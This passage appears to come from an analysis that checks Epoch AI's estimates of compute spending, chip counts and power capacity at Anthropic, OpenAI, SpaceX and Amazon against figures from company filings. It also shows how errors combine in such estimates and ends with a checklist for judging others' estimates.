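A similar check on OpenAI is much less precise. According to Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of the $34 billion in OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts went to Microsoft, or up to $17 billion. Assuming Microsoft's share of OpenAI's $13 billion revenue was a fifth, about $14 billion of the payments were for computing. That leaves roughly $2 billion of the reported $16.3 billion cloud bill for Oracle, CoreWeave and other suppliers. This is plausible, but so is a cloud bill a few billion dollars higher.

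### The missing $2.4 billion

The estimate of Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 was $2.95 billion too low. Compute accounts for $0.53 billion of this and other expenses for $2.42 billion, or 82%.

The gap probably comes from the way Epoch had to calculate the total. The Information reported a projected EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, and Epoch added the two. Depreciation can't explain much of the gap, since Anthropic buys little equipment. But companies often also leave share-based pay and one-off charges out of the EBITDA they show investors. Anthropic's adjusted results for 2026 exclude share-based pay and non-cash donations, according to Sacra.

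Two costs could explain the gap. Anthropic probably recorded its $1.5 billion copyright settlement as an expense in 2025. Its share-based pay was $286 million in the first half of 2025 and $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. If that pay grew steadily, it was about $0.8 billion in the second half of 2025 and $1.1 billion for the whole year. Together the two costs come to $2.6 billion, or $2.3 billion if the projection already included the $300 million of the settlement that Anthropic paid in 2025.

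That closely matches $2.42 billion, but it is still an inference. The coverage of the prospectus doesn't break down the $5.32 billion, and The Information called the projections "optimistic", so Anthropic may have spent more than it planned.

The estimate implied that compute was 70% of Anthropic's expenses, but the filed share is 58%. Someone who used 70% rather than 58% to estimate compute spending at another developer with $10 billion of expenses would get a figure $1.2 billion higher.

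### The cost of serving customers

The Information also reported a gross margin of 40% for 2025, from which Epoch calculated that inference cost $2.7 billion. The coverage doesn't include a filed figure for the full year, but Tom's Hardware gives the cost of revenue as $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025 and $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026. If the cost in the second half of 2025 was between those two figures, the year's total was between $2.0 billion and $3.4 billion. Steady growth would put it at about $2.6 billion, close to Epoch's estimate.

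Even an accurate margin for 2025 would have given a poor estimate of serving costs in 2026. Applying a 40% margin to Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 gives a serving cost of $9.8 billion, about four times the actual cost.

Margins reported in the press for 2024 imply that serving customers cost $750 million to $810 million, depending on whether free users are included. The coverage includes no filed figure to compare with this estimate.

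Epoch AI's estimates of Anthropic's sales through cloud companies had a mixed record. Epoch inferred from press reports that the cloud companies keep 20% to 40% of the price, and that these sales brought in 20% to 25% of Anthropic's 2025 inference revenue. In the first half of 2026, partner fees rose by $2.7 billion while cloud marketplaces brought in about $7.8 billion, so the fee was probably at least 35%, inside Epoch's range. But by then those marketplaces supplied 48% of revenue. The 2025 share may have been higher than Epoch estimated, or it may have grown quickly afterwards.

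### Checks on chips

Filings give financial figures that are audited or that the company is legally responsible for, but they rarely give chip counts. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's prospectus names the four kinds of chip the company uses but does not give each one's share or any capacity in gigawatts. Readers can therefore use the prospectus to check the spending behind an estimate of Anthropic's capacity, but the conversion from dollars to chips remains largely unchecked.

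SpaceX is the main exception because it has disclosed chips, power and spending. By about the end of March 2026, Colossus held 450,000 GPUs, including 110,000 newer GB300s. At the power per chip that Epoch assumes for OpenAI, these would draw about 830 megawatts. SpaceX's prospectus lists about 1 gigawatt for both sites. The two figures agree if SpaceX's includes cooling and other facility loads equal to about a fifth of the IT power. If it covers only IT power, Epoch's method would overestimate the number of chips at Colossus by about 20%.

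This tests only the power conversion. Epoch took many of its chip counts for Colossus from SpaceX's statements, so its estimate for SpaceXAI couldn't have been far from the company's own numbers.

Chipmakers' disclosures can be used to check a different step, estimating the total number of chips sold. Epoch AI came within about 7% for Nvidia, but its first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was 2.5 million chips, far above Amazon's figure of 1.4 million. Epoch had scaled up from about 1.03 million chips at two campuses, which is 41% of its own total but 74% of Amazon's. The campus count may well have been right, and the error could have come entirely from guessing how many chips were elsewhere.

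A much older forecast did better. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley predicted that 1.1 million Trainium2 chips would be produced that year. SemiAnalysis estimated 2025 production at about four times the 2024 level, which implies another 275,000 chips from 2024 and a total of about 1.4 million. One success could be luck, but this method started from total production and so didn't require guessing at unseen sites.

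None of these disclosures shows how many chips OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind uses. The total number of Trainium2 chips, for example, gives little more than an upper limit on how many Anthropic uses.

### Anthropic's spending and its power

The two main pieces of evidence about Anthropic's capacity in 2025 seem to conflict. Based on press figures, Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. But in a memo to investors covered by Quartz (2026), OpenAI put its own capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4, or 74% as much.

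With the filed figures, we can estimate how much each possible explanation contributes.

| Measure | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Spending in 2025, press figures | 42% |
| Spending in 2025, with Anthropic's filed figure | 45% |
| Spending rate at the end of 2025 | About 50% |
| Capacity in H100e, Epoch's estimates | 68% |
| Power, OpenAI's memo | 74% |

Replacing $6.8 billion with the filed $7.33 billion closes only a small part of the gap. Another accounting difference may widen it, because only Anthropic's bill includes the computing behind sales through cloud companies, which Epoch estimates was roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. If the memo's figure for Anthropic excludes that computing, Anthropic's spending should exclude it too, which would lower the 45% to about 40%.

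Anthropic's compute bill was $2.95 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $3.39 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so its annual rate of spending at the end of 2025 was about $12.6 billion. OpenAI's was between $24 billion and $27 billion, which puts Anthropic's rate at 47% to 53% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's spending rose steeply during 2025, but OpenAI's also grew fast, so growth late in the year explains much less than it first appeared to.

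Anthropic's many Trainium2 chips provide less computing per megawatt than newer Nvidia chips. But OpenAI also had plenty of older chips, and Epoch's figures for computing per megawatt across the two fleets differ by only about 3%. That difference explains part of the drop from 74% to 68%, and the rest comes from Epoch's adjustments to the power figures.

OpenAI wrote the memo to persuade investors that it had more computing capacity than Anthropic, which gave it a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. If OpenAI did understate it, the true share was above 74% and the conflict is worse. OpenAI could also have overestimated Anthropic's capacity by mistake, since it had no direct view of Anthropic's contracts, and that would reduce the conflict.

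Cheaper chips have to explain most of the remaining difference. Epoch's capacity estimates imply that OpenAI was paying $1.57 to $1.77 per H100e-hour at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about $1.21, or 23% to 31% less. If three quarters of Anthropic's capacity came from Google's and Amazon's chips, and its Nvidia chips cost the same as OpenAI's, the custom chips would have to be 31% to 42% cheaper per H100e. Google and Amazon pay far less than that for the chips themselves, so they could afford such a discount, but nobody outside the companies has seen the prices.

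Alternatively, Anthropic may have had less than 1.4 gigawatts. If it paid the same prices as OpenAI, it could have rented 820,000 to 920,000 H100e with what it spent, or about 1 gigawatt. Amazon's two campuses had about 0.9 gigawatts of Trainium2 chips. If Anthropic used all the chips at both campuses, that would leave almost nothing for its Google and Nvidia chips, which seems wrong. If it used only the Indiana campus, that would leave almost 0.4 gigawatts, which is possible.

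Cheaper chips seem the better explanation, perhaps with some overestimate by OpenAI. Two companies can pay very different prices for similar capacity, and on a logarithmic scale the price difference accounts for more than half of the gap between 42% and 74%. Late growth accounts for about a sixth.

### Combining errors

Epoch's estimate of 209,000 H100e for Anthropic at the end of 2024 comes from a single division, so it is a simple example of how errors combine. Each range below is meant to contain the true value with 90% probability.

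| | Central value | 90% range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending rate per year | $3.58 billion | $2.73 to $4.47 billion | 1.64 |
| Price per H100e-hour | $1.95 | $1.51 to $2.52 | 1.67 |
| Capacity | 209,000 H100e | 145,000 to 298,000 | 2.06 |

Dividing the lowest spending by the highest price, and the highest spending by the lowest price, gives 124,000 to 338,000 H100e, which is too wide for a 90% range. Spending has a 5% chance of being below its range, and the price has a 5% chance of being above its range. If the errors are independent, the chance of both is only one in 400.

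The better method is to take the logarithm of each top-to-bottom ratio, square it, add the squares and take the square root:

√((ln 1.64)² + (ln 1.67)²) = √(0.243 + 0.262) ≈ 0.711

The exponential of 0.711 is about 2.04, so the top of the combined range should be 2.04 times the bottom. Dividing and multiplying 209,000, the centre of the range, by 1.43 (the square root of 2.04) gives 146,000 to 298,000, almost the same as the range from Epoch's simulation.

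Price accounts for 52% of the uncertainty (0.262 of the squares' total of 0.505), and spending accounts for the other 48%. A little over half of spending's share comes from doubt about how steeply spending grew during 2025, and the rest from doubt about the yearly totals.

Anthropic's filed figures remove most of the doubt about its spending. Hindustan Times reports that compute costs in the second quarter of 2026 were up 300% on a year earlier, which implies $1.39 billion for the second quarter of 2025. Subtracting this from the $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025 leaves $0.94 billion for the first quarter.

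If spending didn't fall during the first quarter, its annual rate at the start of the year was at most four times that quarter's $0.94 billion, or about $3.8 billion. If spending grew as fast in that quarter as in the following ones, the starting rate was about $3.1 billion. Epoch's estimate of $3.58 billion is between these two figures. The simple curve through the two annual totals gave $4 billion, which is above that maximum, so Epoch was right to assume that spending grew more steeply within 2025.

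A new spending range of $3.1 billion to $3.8 billion gives an estimate of about 200,000 H100e, with a range of roughly 150,000 to 265,000. The top of the range is still more than 1.7 times the bottom, down from 2.06 times. Price now accounts for 86% of the uncertainty, so even knowing spending exactly would hardly narrow the range further.

Adding the squares of the errors assumes that the errors are independent. If the bill includes storage and other extras, both the spending and the effective price per chip-hour are higher, so the two errors partly cancel in the division and the calculated range is too wide. If high spending tended to go with low prices, the range would be too narrow.

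### A checklist for other people's estimates

These questions catch most of the errors that a reader can find without redoing the whole estimate:

1. **What date or period does it cover?** A yearly average can be little more than half of the capacity at the end of the year.
2. **What does the starting figure include?** Anthropic's projected EBITDA loss gave a total that was $2.95 billion too low.
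3. **Who produced the figure first?** Five articles based on one leak are one piece of evidence. If a competitor produced it, work out which way its bias would push the answer.
4. **What price does it imply?** Divide the yearly spending rate by the number of H100e and by 8,760. If someone claimed that Anthropic had 3 million H100e at the end of 2025, the price would have been 48 cents an hour, far below any long contract reported that year.
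5. **What does it imply per megawatt?** Fleets of 2025 should provide roughly 700 to 1,200 H100e per megawatt of IT power. A much lower result suggests that the power figure covers the whole facility.
6. **How much did the estimator observe?** An estimate scaled up from two visible campuses depends mainly on the guess about everything else.
7. **Which input is the range most sensitive to?** If the range has no price uncertainty in it, it is probably too narrow.
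8. **Does a method with different inputs agree?** Two estimates that use the same rental price can agree with each other and both be wrong.
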